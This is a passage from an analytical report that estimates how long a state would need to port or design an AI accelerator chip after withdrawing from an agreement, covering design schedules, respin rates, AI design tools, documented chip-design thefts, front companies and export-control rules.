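For analogue circuits, Cadence and Synopsys sell migration tools that copy the circuit diagram, replace each transistor with the nearest equivalent in the new process, and adjust sizes until simulations meet the targets. The vendors developed this software with TSMC, largely for moves between TSMC's own processes. A state moving a block from TSMC to a domestic factory would first have to work out how the two sets of transistors correspond. If the block were a fast connection, the state would still have to wait for a test chip.

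Independent evidence is scarce, partly because vendors' licences have commonly barred customers from publishing comparisons. The most detailed public dispute is about a related task, arranging large blocks in a floor plan. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that their AI system could do this in under six hours and match or beat human experts. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that a commercial Cadence program and an older search technique usually did better. The Google researchers replied that the San Diego team had used too little computing power and had not first trained the system on earlier designs, which the method relies on. Google has kept using the system for its own AI chips, which suggests it is useful but does not show how it compares with other tools.

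Prices are weak evidence that customers find such tools useful. Kundojjala and colleagues report Synopsys's claim that contract renewals bring in about 20% more when they include AI tools. But large customers buy many tools in one bundle, and their finance departments can't easily tell what each is worth.

AI systems have improved greatly since those tests, and agents that write scripts and fix timing faults could now speed up most of the desk work in a port. In an optimistic case, an assessor could reasonably assume that placement and routing take half as long. But a cut-off would eventually stop DSO.ai and Cerebrus, along with the layout software they control.

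### A worked schedule for a level 2 design

Suppose a state has the RTL and tests for an accelerator that TSMC used to make, and wants to make it in a domestic factory whose process files are complete. The team has working design software throughout. The durations below are illustrative and towards the upper end of the published ranges, except those for the HBM connection, which are the same as in the earlier example.

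| Task | Months | Starts after | Ends in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load and check process files | 1 | – | 1 |
| Remap logic and replace on-chip memories | 2 | Process files | 3 |
| Verify changed logic | 3 | Remapping | 6 |
| Floor plan | 1 | Remapping | 4 |
| Placement and routing | 3 | Floor plan | 7 |
| Sign-off | 1 | Routing and verification | 8 |
| Design new HBM connection | 9 | Process files | 10 |
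| Make and measure its test chip | 7 | Connection design | 17 |
| Fit connection into layout and repeat sign-off | 2 | Connection and layout | 12 or 19 |

If the factory already has an HBM connection, the team skips the last three tasks, and the longest chain of tasks runs from the process files through remapping, floor plan and routing to sign-off. Otherwise, the longest chain includes the work on the connection. The last column applies the design-delay formula to a factory that needs nine months to prepare and a team that starts the day preparation begins.

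| Situation | Longest chain (months) | Masks ordered | Design delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM connection exists | 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 | Month 9, when the factory is ready | 0 |
| New connection, no test chip | 1 + 9 + 2 | Month 12 | 3 months |
| New connection, with test chip | 1 + 9 + 7 + 2 | Month 19 | 10 months |

The tape-out date depends on the longest chain of dependent tasks. If migration software halved the time for placement and routing, a team with an existing connection would save a month and a half on that step but finish the design only one month earlier, in month 7, because sign-off would then have to wait for verification. A team designing a new connection would gain nothing, since its layout already has to wait for the connection. Its layout could run two months late without delaying the tape-out.

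With the slower phone-memory fallback, a port would be ready in about month 8, and the team could develop the HBM version alongside it.

A state's row in the schedule depends partly on whether it has a memory connection for the new process. A Chinese designer moving from Samsung to SMIC could be in the first row if Innosilicon's HBM3 connection for SMIC works as advertised, and in one of the others if it does not. Intel has made a server processor, the Xeon Max, with an HBM2e connection on its Intel 7 process, so it could probably port Gaudi 3, which uses the same type of memory, to Intel 7 without designing the connection from scratch. The ported chip would be larger, because Intel 7 is less dense than the TSMC process Gaudi 3 was designed for. Japan would be in the second or third row unless it already had a memory connection for Rapidus's process.

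## Designing a new AI chip from the start

A state at level 0 has no chip to port. Its engineers must decide what to build, write the logic and prove that it works before they can start on the layout. An experienced company working at a normal pace needs about 18 to 36 months from the first architecture work to tape-out. Google reached tape-out with its first AI chip in less than a year. A team that has never designed a processor could need three or four years.

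### Time, staff and cost

The 12-to-24-month range used so far starts when engineers begin writing RTL. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the whole path from architecture to tape-out at 18 to 36 months, which suggests that architecture adds about 6 to 12 months. The estimate is rough because the two ranges come from different sources. Krishna and colleagues work at Verkor, which builds AI agents to design chips, so they have some reason to make the usual process look slow. An interviewee on SemiWiki gave a similar figure of two to three years from concept to first samples. That includes making the wafers, for which Wong and colleagues allow three to four months.

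The architecture stage is probably the easiest one for a state to shorten. In a company, planners study the competition, estimate what customers will want and wait for managers to approve a budget. A government with one customer and one purpose could skip most of that and start from the published outline of an existing chip.

The table estimates the staff and cost of each step. The durations are published figures for advanced processes, including 7 nanometres. The team sizes are assumptions, because companies rarely publish them. The cost of $350,000 a year per engineer is also an assumption. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that design companies without factories spend $80,000 to $150,000 of this yearly cost on tools, licensed blocks and verification.

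| Step | Months | Engineers | Engineer-years | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6–12 | 30 | 15–30 | 5–11 |
| RTL and verification | 8–15 | 150 | 100–188 | 35–66 |
| Layout and timing | 4–7 | 80 | 27–47 | 9–16 |
| Final rule checks | About 1 | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| Firmware and software, in parallel | 12–24 | 60 | 60–120 | 21–42 |
| Total | 18–36 | | 205–388 | 72–136 |

The table has no separate row for writing the RTL because the published shares for verification and layout already add up to the whole schedule. Engineers write most of the RTL while colleagues test the parts that are ready.

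Masks, emulators, licensed blocks and packaging cost extra. Krishna and colleagues put the full cost of a new chip at over $400 million, though that probably describes a leading-edge product with several rounds of corrections. A government that can run an advanced factory can afford that, but it may have more trouble finding engineers for the 100 to 190 engineer-years of verification work. A manager at a verification-software vendor told eeNews Europe that the skilled workforce can meet only 20% of demand. Apple employs more than 8,000 chip designers. A country with a large phone-chip company could therefore move enough people to an AI chip, but a country with a few small design houses could not.

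### What real programmes took

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the best-known example of a fast chip project. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months, while still hiring the team. The first version went into service without any mask corrections. According to The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit*, the chips were in Google's data centres by early 2015, which puts the start of the project in late 2013 or early 2014.

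The tape-out date is not public, but the other dates narrow the range. The Register (2016) reported that Google went from first tested silicon to production use within 22 days. If the wafers took three to four months, tape-out came ten or eleven months after the project started. It may have been slightly later, since a 28-nanometre wafer needs fewer steps than one made on an advanced process.

In a retrospective that The Chip Letter quotes, Google's engineers say the first TPU's 15-month schedule was much shorter than is standard and that later TPUs had "multiyear design cycles".

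Meta's first accelerator, MTIA, is closer to a breakout chip in one respect, because TSMC made it on a 7-nanometre process. Joshi's *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* reports that Meta began in 2020 and planned a full rollout in 2022. After about two years Meta had a working chip, but it was less useful than the company had hoped, and Meta decided not to use it widely.

Meta (2026) says that the industry typically launches a new AI chip every one to two years, and that it can release one every six months or less by reusing modular designs. This is the interval between launches, and each chip can take much longer to develop. StorageReview gives two years as the typical time from design to production. A company that needed two years per chip and launched one every six months would have four in progress at once.

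| Programme | Process | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, first version | 28 nm | Late 2013 or early 2014 | In service after 15 months; tape-out probably after 10 or 11 |
| Google's later TPUs | Newer | Not public | Multiyear design cycles |
| Meta MTIA, first version | 7 nm | 2020 | Rollout planned for 2022, then mostly dropped |
| Meta MTIA 300 to 500 | Newer | Not public | Four generations planned within two years |

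An assessor can use the first TPU as a realistic lower limit and the MTIA as a reasonable central case. Meta's current pace is a poor guide to level 0, because a state that already had modular designs to reuse would be higher on the scale.

### Why a state in a hurry could go faster

A state could also use several of Google's shortcuts. The first TPU consisted mainly of copies of one small circuit, which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. Google arranged 65,536 copies in a square grid, with each passing data to its neighbours. Control logic, which is irregular and often has hard-to-find faults, took up less than 2% of the chip. Engineers could test the small circuit thoroughly and then check only how the copies worked together.

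Repetition may also save time after tape-out. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large AI chip, estimates that mask preparation takes two to three months for the newest processes. It argues that a highly regular layout would shorten this step because the software would have fewer different patterns to correct. Nobody has built the chip, so this saving is a prediction.

A modest clock speed makes a chip easier to lay out. The TPU ran at 700 megahertz, which gives each signal about 1.4 billionths of a second to arrive, twice as long as at 1.4 gigahertz. Google's engineers say timing was easy to meet because of the slow clock and the 28-nanometre process, which was old enough for the factory to have fixed its faults. The equivalent choice for SMIC would be to use N+2 rather than N+3.

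The first TPU performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 736, well below the threshold of about 2,000 worked out earlier for a state with six months to stockpile. At 700 megahertz, a larger version would need about 179,000 multiplying circuits to reach 2,000, or 2.7 times as many as the TPU had. A grid of 512 by 512 would give a TPP of about 2,900 and would fit easily on a chip made with a 7-nanometre-class process. But the first TPU could only run models that had already been trained. Training needs circuits that handle fractions over a wide range of sizes, and these are larger and harder to verify. A training chip also needs much faster memory.

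A state can use a larger chip or a worse process if the chip's design tolerates manufacturing defects. Suppose a 600-square-millimetre processor has 32 identical cores covering 70% of its area, and the factory has 0.26 defects per square centimetre, as in the earlier example. About 21% of the processors would have no defects. If the chip could run with up to four cores switched off, about 62% would be usable, and the slowest of these would run at seven eighths of full speed. This assumes that a defect in a core spoils only that core. Spare cores don't protect against design mistakes, because a mistake in one core's logic appears in all 32.

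A state could also leave out features that customers expect. When Krishna and colleagues had their AI system build an accelerator block, they told it to leave out error handling. A state that writes all the software for its chip could accept the same limits.

### Why it might go slower

Harry Foster, who runs a large survey of chip projects for Siemens, argues in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that companies designing their first chips lack the knowledge older chipmakers have built up. He says they hire good engineers but underestimate verification and treat it as overhead. He thinks verification should take 60 to 70% of the effort. Siemens sells verification software, so it would gain if more companies agreed, but Kundojjala and colleagues give a similar share for advanced chips.

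First-time designers usually hire or contract the experience they lack. For its first processor, Google recruited veterans such as Norm Jouppi, one of the main designers of an earlier commercial processor, and LSI Corporation, now part of Broadcom, helped turn the design into silicon. Meta also develops its chips with Broadcom, according to a Meta technical post (2026). Broadcom is American and would probably stop working for a state that had just left an agreement, so that state would need experienced people of its own. Huawei has such people in China, and Samsung has them in South Korea.

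Weak verification can delay a chip even when every part has passed its own tests. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail only when firmware, power management and real workloads interact, although each block is correct and the software has started on an emulator. A team short of emulators would find more of these failures after manufacture.

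An inexperienced team might need three or four years to develop a fast memory connection, and could still be working on it after all its other work is done. Having to switch to weaker design software would slow the team further.

The table uses this evidence to estimate Td in the design-delay formula, assuming that the factory needs nine months to prepare and that the designers have no head start. The ranges are judgements.

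| Team | Td (months) | Design delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, simple chip, all blocks available | 12–15 | 3–6 |
| Experienced, ordinary accelerator, all blocks available | 18–36 | 9–27 |
| First-time team that must also design a fast memory connection | 36–48 | 27–39 |

The time estimate for the simple chip is slightly longer than the first TPU's ten or eleven months because a 7-nanometre-class layout has to pass many more checks. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that verification takes 10 to 50 times as much computing at 7 nanometres as at 28 for a chip with the same number of gates. A first-time team could move partway up the table by using phone memory and accepting a slower chip.

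### How often the first chip fails

Siemens and the Wilson Research Group survey chip projects every two years and ask how many versions each needed before production. For about 20 years, roughly 30% of projects went into production with the first version. The share then fell to 24% in Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, 14.4% in 2024, and 5% in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

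Chance alone is unlikely to explain the latest fall, from 14.4% to 5%. The 2026 survey's companion summary, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports 320 participants working on custom chips. In a sample that size, random variation would normally move a result of 5% by only two or three points. A change in who took part could explain some of the fall. Designers of processors and AI accelerators were strongly represented in 2026, and their chips are among the hardest to get right. Siemens also changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the earlier drop from 24% to 14.4% is less certain.

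These numbers don't measure what an assessor needs to know. A project counts as a failure if it needed a second version before production for any reason, including logic faults, badly tuned analogue circuits, low yield and poor reliability in the 2022 survey. A chip that computed correctly but ran too hot for a commercial server would count the same as one that never started up.

Many companies also expect to need a second version of a chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, and that many respins result from changes in the specification. A state that froze its specification would avoid some of these respins.

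The survey is good evidence that first chips rarely satisfy the companies that ordered them, but it does not measure how often they are useless. The first TPU went straight into service, and the first MTIA ran but disappointed Meta. These two well-known projects are too few to estimate that rate.

### What respins would add

A commercial company usually has to accept the 6 to 12 months that a respin takes, because its customers will not buy a flawed product. Nenni (2026), in *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan*, describes respins as mistakes that can cost millions of dollars and damage customers' confidence. A state in a breakout has no outside customers to satisfy, so it could choose to use a flawed chip instead of waiting for a respin.

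Its engineers could work around many faults by switching off a broken core, lowering the clock speed, or having the compiler avoid an instruction that gives wrong answers. Faults in the clock network, the power supply or the only connection to memory are much harder to work around.

Let p be the chance that the first chip is too flawed to use, and r the months a respin takes. Suppose that the second version is half as likely to fail as the first, and that the third always works. The expected delay is then

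E = r × (p + p²/2)

| Chance that the first chip is unusable | Expected delay with 6-month respins | Expected delay with 12-month respins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 30% | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 60% | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| 95% (every first chip that failed in the 2026 survey) | 8.4 months | 16.8 months |

A value of 30% seems reasonable for an experienced team and 60% for a first-time one, but both are guesses. Using 95% would greatly overstate the delay, because that would mean the state refuses every chip that a company would have corrected.

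The average delay can mislead because it is not one of the possible outcomes. If p is 30%, the state has a 70% chance of no delay and a 30% chance of a delay of at least six months. An assessor who wants to avoid underestimating the state should plan for no delay. Even a respin would not necessarily stop production, because the state could keep making a slightly flawed chip while its engineers prepared the corrected version.

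Respins come after the first masks, so they lengthen breakout time without adding to D.

### What AI changes

AI systems now do substantial parts of chip design, and the evidence for single tasks is strong. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants in a 2026 survey use AI or machine learning in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% use it across the whole verification process. Participants use it most to find the causes of faults and to write tests. Their main difficulties are fitting it into existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results.

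Chinese vendors report gains too. Empyrean says AI agents cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). The US company Synopsys has reported speeding up one route to validated RTL by as much as 50 times. Wang (2026) warns in *Between Spark and Silicon* against treating such figures as reductions in the time needed for a whole chip, because each vendor chose its own task and starting point.

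The effect on a whole project depends on how much of the schedule the faster task occupies. If a task takes a share f of the schedule and AI makes it g times faster, a project of T months shortens to

T × (1 − f + f/g)

The table applies this to 18 months from RTL to tape-out, the middle of the published range.

| What AI speeds up | Share of schedule | Speed-up | New schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
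| One four-week task | 5% | 4 times | 17.3 months |
| Writing RTL, if it delays the project by a tenth | 10% | 50 times | 16.2 months |
| All verification | 65% | 2 times | 12.2 months |
| All verification and layout | 95% | 2 times | 9.5 months |
| All verification and layout | 95% | 4 times | 5.2 months |

Doubling the speed of verification therefore saves more than three times as much as writing the RTL 50 times faster. Wang also sees the greatest danger in verification. An agent that misreads a requirement may write tests containing the same mistake, and the chip will then pass them. Several agents may miss the same errors, so running more of them does not provide an independent check. Agents can also produce new versions faster than simulators and human reviewers can examine them.

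Verkor has come closest to a complete chip design made by AI. In late 2025 its system, Design Conductor, designed a simple processor in 12 hours. The next version, which Krishna and colleagues described in May 2026, worked without help for 80 hours to design a block that runs language models faster. Starting from a research paper, a software version and about a page of instructions, it chose the architecture, wrote and tested the logic, and produced a layout for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Krishna and colleagues say the new system can handle tasks 80 times larger than the old one could.

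The block is much smaller than an AI chip, at an estimated 5.7 square millimetres on TSMC's 16-nanometre process compared with about 400 for an Ascend 950 processor. Much of the larger chip consists of copies of the same circuits, so it is not 70 times harder to design, but it also needs memory connections, links and power management. The block ran at 125 megahertz on the FPGA. Because it had few simulation servers, the system could test a complete language model only on very short inputs of 64 tokens. Those tests still led it to find and correct an error in one of its arithmetic circuits.

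The same system also used OpenROAD to lay out an encryption circuit that reached 3.2 gigahertz on ASAP7, the imitation 7-nanometre process. An agent can therefore work with tools that no vendor can switch off, but the result is weak evidence that the agent's layouts would pass a real factory's checks.

AI can shorten the months of emulation only by choosing better tests or finding the causes of faults sooner, and it does little to speed up test-chip production. An assessor could therefore use the 9.5-month row as a fast case for a strong team. Architecture work beforehand would add two or three months, so the state would order masks about a year after starting, and a factory that needed nine months to get ready would wait another three. The 5.2-month row is possible but would require faster emulation or less of it.

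These estimates will soon be out of date. Verkor's system made its 80-fold jump in about five months, and the engineers who answered the 2026 survey began many of their chips before agents this capable existed. An assessor should redo the calculation with each new generation of models.

The strongest AI models on sale at the end of 2026 come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Design teams in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe can buy access to them, though Washington could order the companies to cut off the foreign teams. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind. Many of these are free to download, so any state that had copied one could keep using it after a cut-off.

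## Stolen designs, front companies and other covert acquisition

A state with no AI chip design could try to steal one. With the complete source files of a working chip, it would be at level 2 and could port the design in five to eight months instead of spending 18 to 36 months designing its own. No public case shows a state obtaining such files. Courts and governments have documented thefts and illegal sales of technical documents, design software, manufacturing know-how and finished processors. Of these, only the processors clearly gave anyone working AI chips sooner, and that supply would end when the state left an agreement.

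### The Google TPU documents

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets in them into seven categories. Two concern Google's AI chip, the TPU, and cover its instruction sets, the internal specifications of its computing cores, memory connection and chip-to-chip links, and the design and performance of TPU machines. The other five cover software for TPUs, machines and software for GPUs (the graphics processors Google buys for AI work), and a network card.

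None of the seven categories mentions RTL, a netlist or a layout. Ding had PDF copies of internal documents. A team that received them would know in detail what a TPU does, but would still have to write the logic and verify it. That team would be at level 0, with part of the architecture stage done.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of an AI supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years. The defence answered that Ding never used, passed on or tried to sell the files, that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some of the content was already in patents. Even the prosecution's claim concerned a supercomputer, which is mostly a matter of connecting and managing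 chips, and Ding's start-up in China proposed to build that kind of management software. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding intended to help state-controlled organisations develop custom AI chips. No chip is known to have resulted.

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven counts of economic espionage because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew the theft would. He let the seven theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year and is appealing.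 In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Google took 19 months to discover the extent of Ding's copying, although its systems logged such transfers. It noticed one upload in early December 2023, and Ding signed a statement that all the copies were gone. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Its investigators searched the older network records only after that, and found a year of copying. An assessor should therefore assume that a thief will finish copying before anyone checks the records.

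### Cadence and the military university

In the illegal sales described earlier, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied much more complete goods, which were genuine, current products with the vendor's support. The buyer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which the United States put on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers that it believed supported nuclear weapons research. According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the subsidiary kept supplying the university under an alias until September 2020. Its employees installed design hardware on campus, and university staff downloaded software and design blocks from Cadence's website.

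*DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* (Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) puts Cadence's revenue from the sales at $45.3 million, which is about $8 million a year. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a design company spends $80,000 to $150,000 per engineer each year on tools, blocks and verification. At that rate, $8 million would equip 50 to 100 engineers. The university could have equipped more, since it probably bought from other vendors too.

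The court papers do not name a chip that the university designed with these tools, so the time saved is hard to measure. Design tools alone do not move a state up the readiness scale, but they spare it a switch to weaker software, which in the earlier layout example would have lengthened the work from five months to ten and a half. The tools therefore save up to about five months per layout, for as long as they keep running.

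Cadence's lawyers in the United States noticed the link between the alias and the university in about September 2020 and stopped the sales. A month later, Cadence agreed to let the alias pass its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese processor company. Cadence asked Phytium for a written assurance about military use and confirmed that it had a separate address, but employees in China already knew that Phytium worked closely with the university. Deliveries continued until February 2021, and the United States listed Phytium that April. The checks failed because they relied on documents and the employees who knew about the ties to the university had sales targets to meet.

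Duffy and colleagues also report that gaps in Cadence's systems let Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron keep downloading after the United States had listed them. This is a small piece of evidence that Huawei's access to design software did not end when it was listed.

An alias inside the country would be much less useful in a breakout, because it would also lose its supply if vendors stopped serving the whole country, as they did in 2025.

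### Huawei's processors from TSMC

TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei in mid-September 2020, according to Taiwan News. In autumn 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC processor inside, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The Japan Times (2025) reported that the processor matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei gave its own design to Sophgo, which gave it to TSMC. Sophgo denied doing any direct business with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

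Huawei already had the design files in this case and used the front customer to get access to a better factory. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* puts the total at nearly three million processors. At two per chip, that would be enough for 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, which together have the peak speed of about 1.2 million H100s. This is some 90 times what the example training run needs. The number of finished chips must have been lower, because packaging ruins some processors.

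Because SMIC started slowly, the purchases probably gave Huawei large numbers of chips a year or two earlier than SMIC could have. They did little to make the design ready for production at SMIC, but they let Huawei's programmers and customers work with real chips in the meantime.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that a factory cannot tell from a layout who developed it or who will use it, but says TSMC should have been suspicious because the design for an expensive processor with tens of billions of transistors came from a little-known company with links to a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC has since become more careful, and in early 2025 it dropped a Singapore customer, PowerAIR, after an internal investigation.

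The discovery depended on Huawei selling the chips, which let outsiders buy one and open it. A state preparing a breakout could keep such chips in government data centres, where no laboratory would examine them.

### Stolen manufacturing knowledge

Thieves have also taken knowledge of how to make chips. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers with taking trade secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Two were on TSMC's staff, and the third had left TSMC for the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron. TSMC had noticed unusual activity during routine monitoring. Prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron win orders for its etching machines, so the theft did not bring any state closer to a working chip.

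The Samsung cases are more worrying because the knowledge reached a Chinese manufacturer. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over memory technology that went to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker founded in 2016. They said a former Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of production steps by hand, and that CXMT reached volume production of that class of memory in 2023. Even with the copied steps and experienced Samsung staff, CXMT had needed years. In a 2023 case, prosecutors accused a former Samsung executive of using stolen drawings to plan a copy of a Samsung factory in the Chinese city of Xi'an, but the investment fell through and the copy was never built.

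A stolen recipe shortens the factory's preparation time (Tf) but not the design time (Td), so it brings the masks forward only when the factory takes longer than the design. If a port finished in month 7 and the factory needed nine months, a recipe that cut the factory's time to six months would bring the masks forward by two months, from month 9 to month 7, when the port is finished.

Recipes also depend on particular machines. Instructions for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which uses EUV lithography, would be of little use to SMIC.

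### What each kind of stolen material is worth

A stolen layout is the most finished form of a design, but it works only with the manufacturing process it was drawn for. The designer's copy may also contain only outlines of licensed blocks such as the memory interface.

Engineers could try to reconstruct the logic from a stolen layout. Software can recognise transistors and gates, as it already does when checking a layout against its netlist. The result would be a list of many millions of gates without the names, comments or structure that explain what they are for. Porting the chip means changing the logic around new on-chip memories, which is slow for a team that does not understand the logic. The thief would also lack the rest of the production package, such as test programs and firmware.

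A stolen logic description avoids most of these problems because the state's engineers can read it, change it and synthesise it for their own factory. The verification tests are nearly as valuable as the code, because without them the engineers can't easily tell whether a change has broken something and would have to write new tests from the specification.

Architecture documents save less time, but they help programmers as well as chip designers. Google publishes much of the compiler for its TPUs, but not the part that produces the chip's own instructions. Anyone writing that part for a copied chip would need the instruction set, which was among the material Ding took.

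The table estimates the effect of each kind of material for a state at level 0. It assumes that a new design would take 18 to 36 months, that the design software works, and that a memory connection exists for the declared fab. The ranges are judgements.

| What the state obtains | Level afterwards | Design months left | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture documents | 0 | 16–30 | 2–6 |
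| Layout for another factory's process, nothing else | 0 | 15–36 | 0–3 |
| Logic description of a working chip, without tests | 2 | 8–14 | 10–22 |
| Logic description of a working chip, with tests | 2 | 5–8 | 13–28 |
| Signed-off layout for the declared fab's own process | 3 or 4 | 0 | 18–36 |
| Design software | No change | Depends on the design | Up to about 5 per layout |
| Manufacturing recipe | No change | No change | None in design |
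| Finished foreign processors | No change | No change | None in design, but chips are available at once |

If the state also had to design its own memory connection, a stolen logic description with tests would save only about 6 to 17 months, because designing the connection would take longer than the rest of the port.

The fifth row differs from ordinary theft because a government that controlled a factory could take its customers' chip designs without spying. The factory already holds their signed-off layouts, as TSMC does in Taiwan.

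### How much weight to give theft

The table tells an assessor what theft could save but not how likely it is. Let c be the chance that the state secretly holds the logic description and tests of a suitable chip. Suppose a new design would take 24 months, a port seven and the factory nine, and the designers have no head start. The design delay is then 15 months without the stolen files and zero with them, so the average delay is

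15 × (1 − c)

A 10% chance of theft cuts the average delay from 15 months to 13.5, and a 30% chance cuts it to 10.5. As with respins, the average doesn't show the case that should worry other governments most, in which there is no delay at all, so the assessor should report that case separately.

The public record is weak evidence that c is low. Google looked through Ding's old records because Ding spoke at an investor conference, and TechInsights could open Huawei's chips because Huawei sold them. A state that stole a design for use only in a breakout would have no reason to seek investors or sell chips before it withdrew. But companies guard complete source files more closely than general documentation, and a theft that included the code, the tests and the software would be much larger than Ding's. A value of 5 to 10% seems reasonable for a state with a capable intelligence service and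 no design of its own, though this is a guess. The value barely matters for China, because Huawei already has a design in production at SMIC.

### Rules aimed at front companies

The US government responded to the Sophgo case by shifting the burden of proof onto factories. In November 2024 it told TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025 BIS issued a due-diligence rule for chip factories and packaging companies worldwide that fall under US export controls. Unless they can show otherwise, they must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is an AI data-centre chip, which needs a licence for export to China.

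The 2025 rule gave them three main ways to do so. First, the designer could have US approval, or qualify for temporary authorisation because it had its headquarters in a trusted country. Second, the factory could package the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Third, a packaging company with US approval could confirm that the chip was under this limit. The limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory was due to rise from 2027. The count applies to the finished package, because a factory that ships bare processors can't know how many of them someone will later join together.

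The rule would probably have caught the Sophgo order. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on a 7-nanometre process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, a 666-square-millimetre Ascend processor would have about 44 billion, well above the limit.

The transistor limit suits commercial AI chips better than breakout chips. The A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so a similar chip with 30 billion transistors would have about 2,800. That is still above the threshold of 2,000 worked out earlier for a state with six months to stockpile. Ordinary performance-based export limits might cover such a chip, but the factory would no longer have to presume that the chip needs a licence.

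The interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows these routes. BIS aims it at designers in places where AI chips need an export licence, and says it wants oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster explains that the remaining routes depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The parent company's location matters because a front company can register almost anywhere. Singapore is now one of the places where AI chips need a licence, so a designer there, as PowerAIR was, would probably face closer checks. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the details may change.

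These measures depend on honest information about who owns a company, and the Phytium episode shows how easily a supplier can accept a false answer. They also rely on American power over foreign factories, which comes from the US technology in their machines. They would not slow the United States if it left an agreement.

### Foreign-made processors after withdrawal

Once a state had openly left an agreement, other governments could stop their factories from making any advanced chips for its companies, including chips ordered through front companies. Covert orders would then help the state only through processors already delivered. In October 2025, a year after TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, TechInsights announced that it had found TSMC processors in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*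 (2025). This is consistent with a stockpile large enough to last many months, although Huawei may have built the samples earlier.

A stockpile can be small and still be useful. The example run of 13,000 H100s would take about 16,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with two processors. If every processor worked, the 32,500 needed would fit on roughly 400 wafers, which would fill 17 of the 25-wafer boxes that factories use. The state would also need about 130,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a plant to package them with the processors. The assessor should count such a stockpile as chips that become available as fast as the state can package them, and leave the design delay for the declared fab unchanged.

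## Preparations made before withdrawal, and the signs they leave

A state that expects to leave an agreement can finish its own chip design while the agreement is still in force. Design is the easiest part of a breakout to prepare in secret, because it needs engineers and computers but no fab.

The computers used for chip design would probably not reveal the work. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. A design project with 5,000 servers drawing 500 watts each would use 2.5 megawatts plus cooling. Most of those servers would contain ordinary processors, so they would not appear in a register of AI chips. Harack and colleagues consider computing hardware easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. By that reasoning, a chip design is harder to control than hardware until a factory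 makes the chip, because until then it is only data.

### What a state could hold ready

The materials a state could store go out of date at very different speeds. The table combines estimates from earlier sections, and its repair times assume the team has working design software.

| What the state holds | What makes it go out of date | Time needed to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified logic description and its tests | Departure of the engineers who understand it | Little, if they left good records |
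| Layout signed off for the declared fab | Updates to the process files | About a month of new checks |
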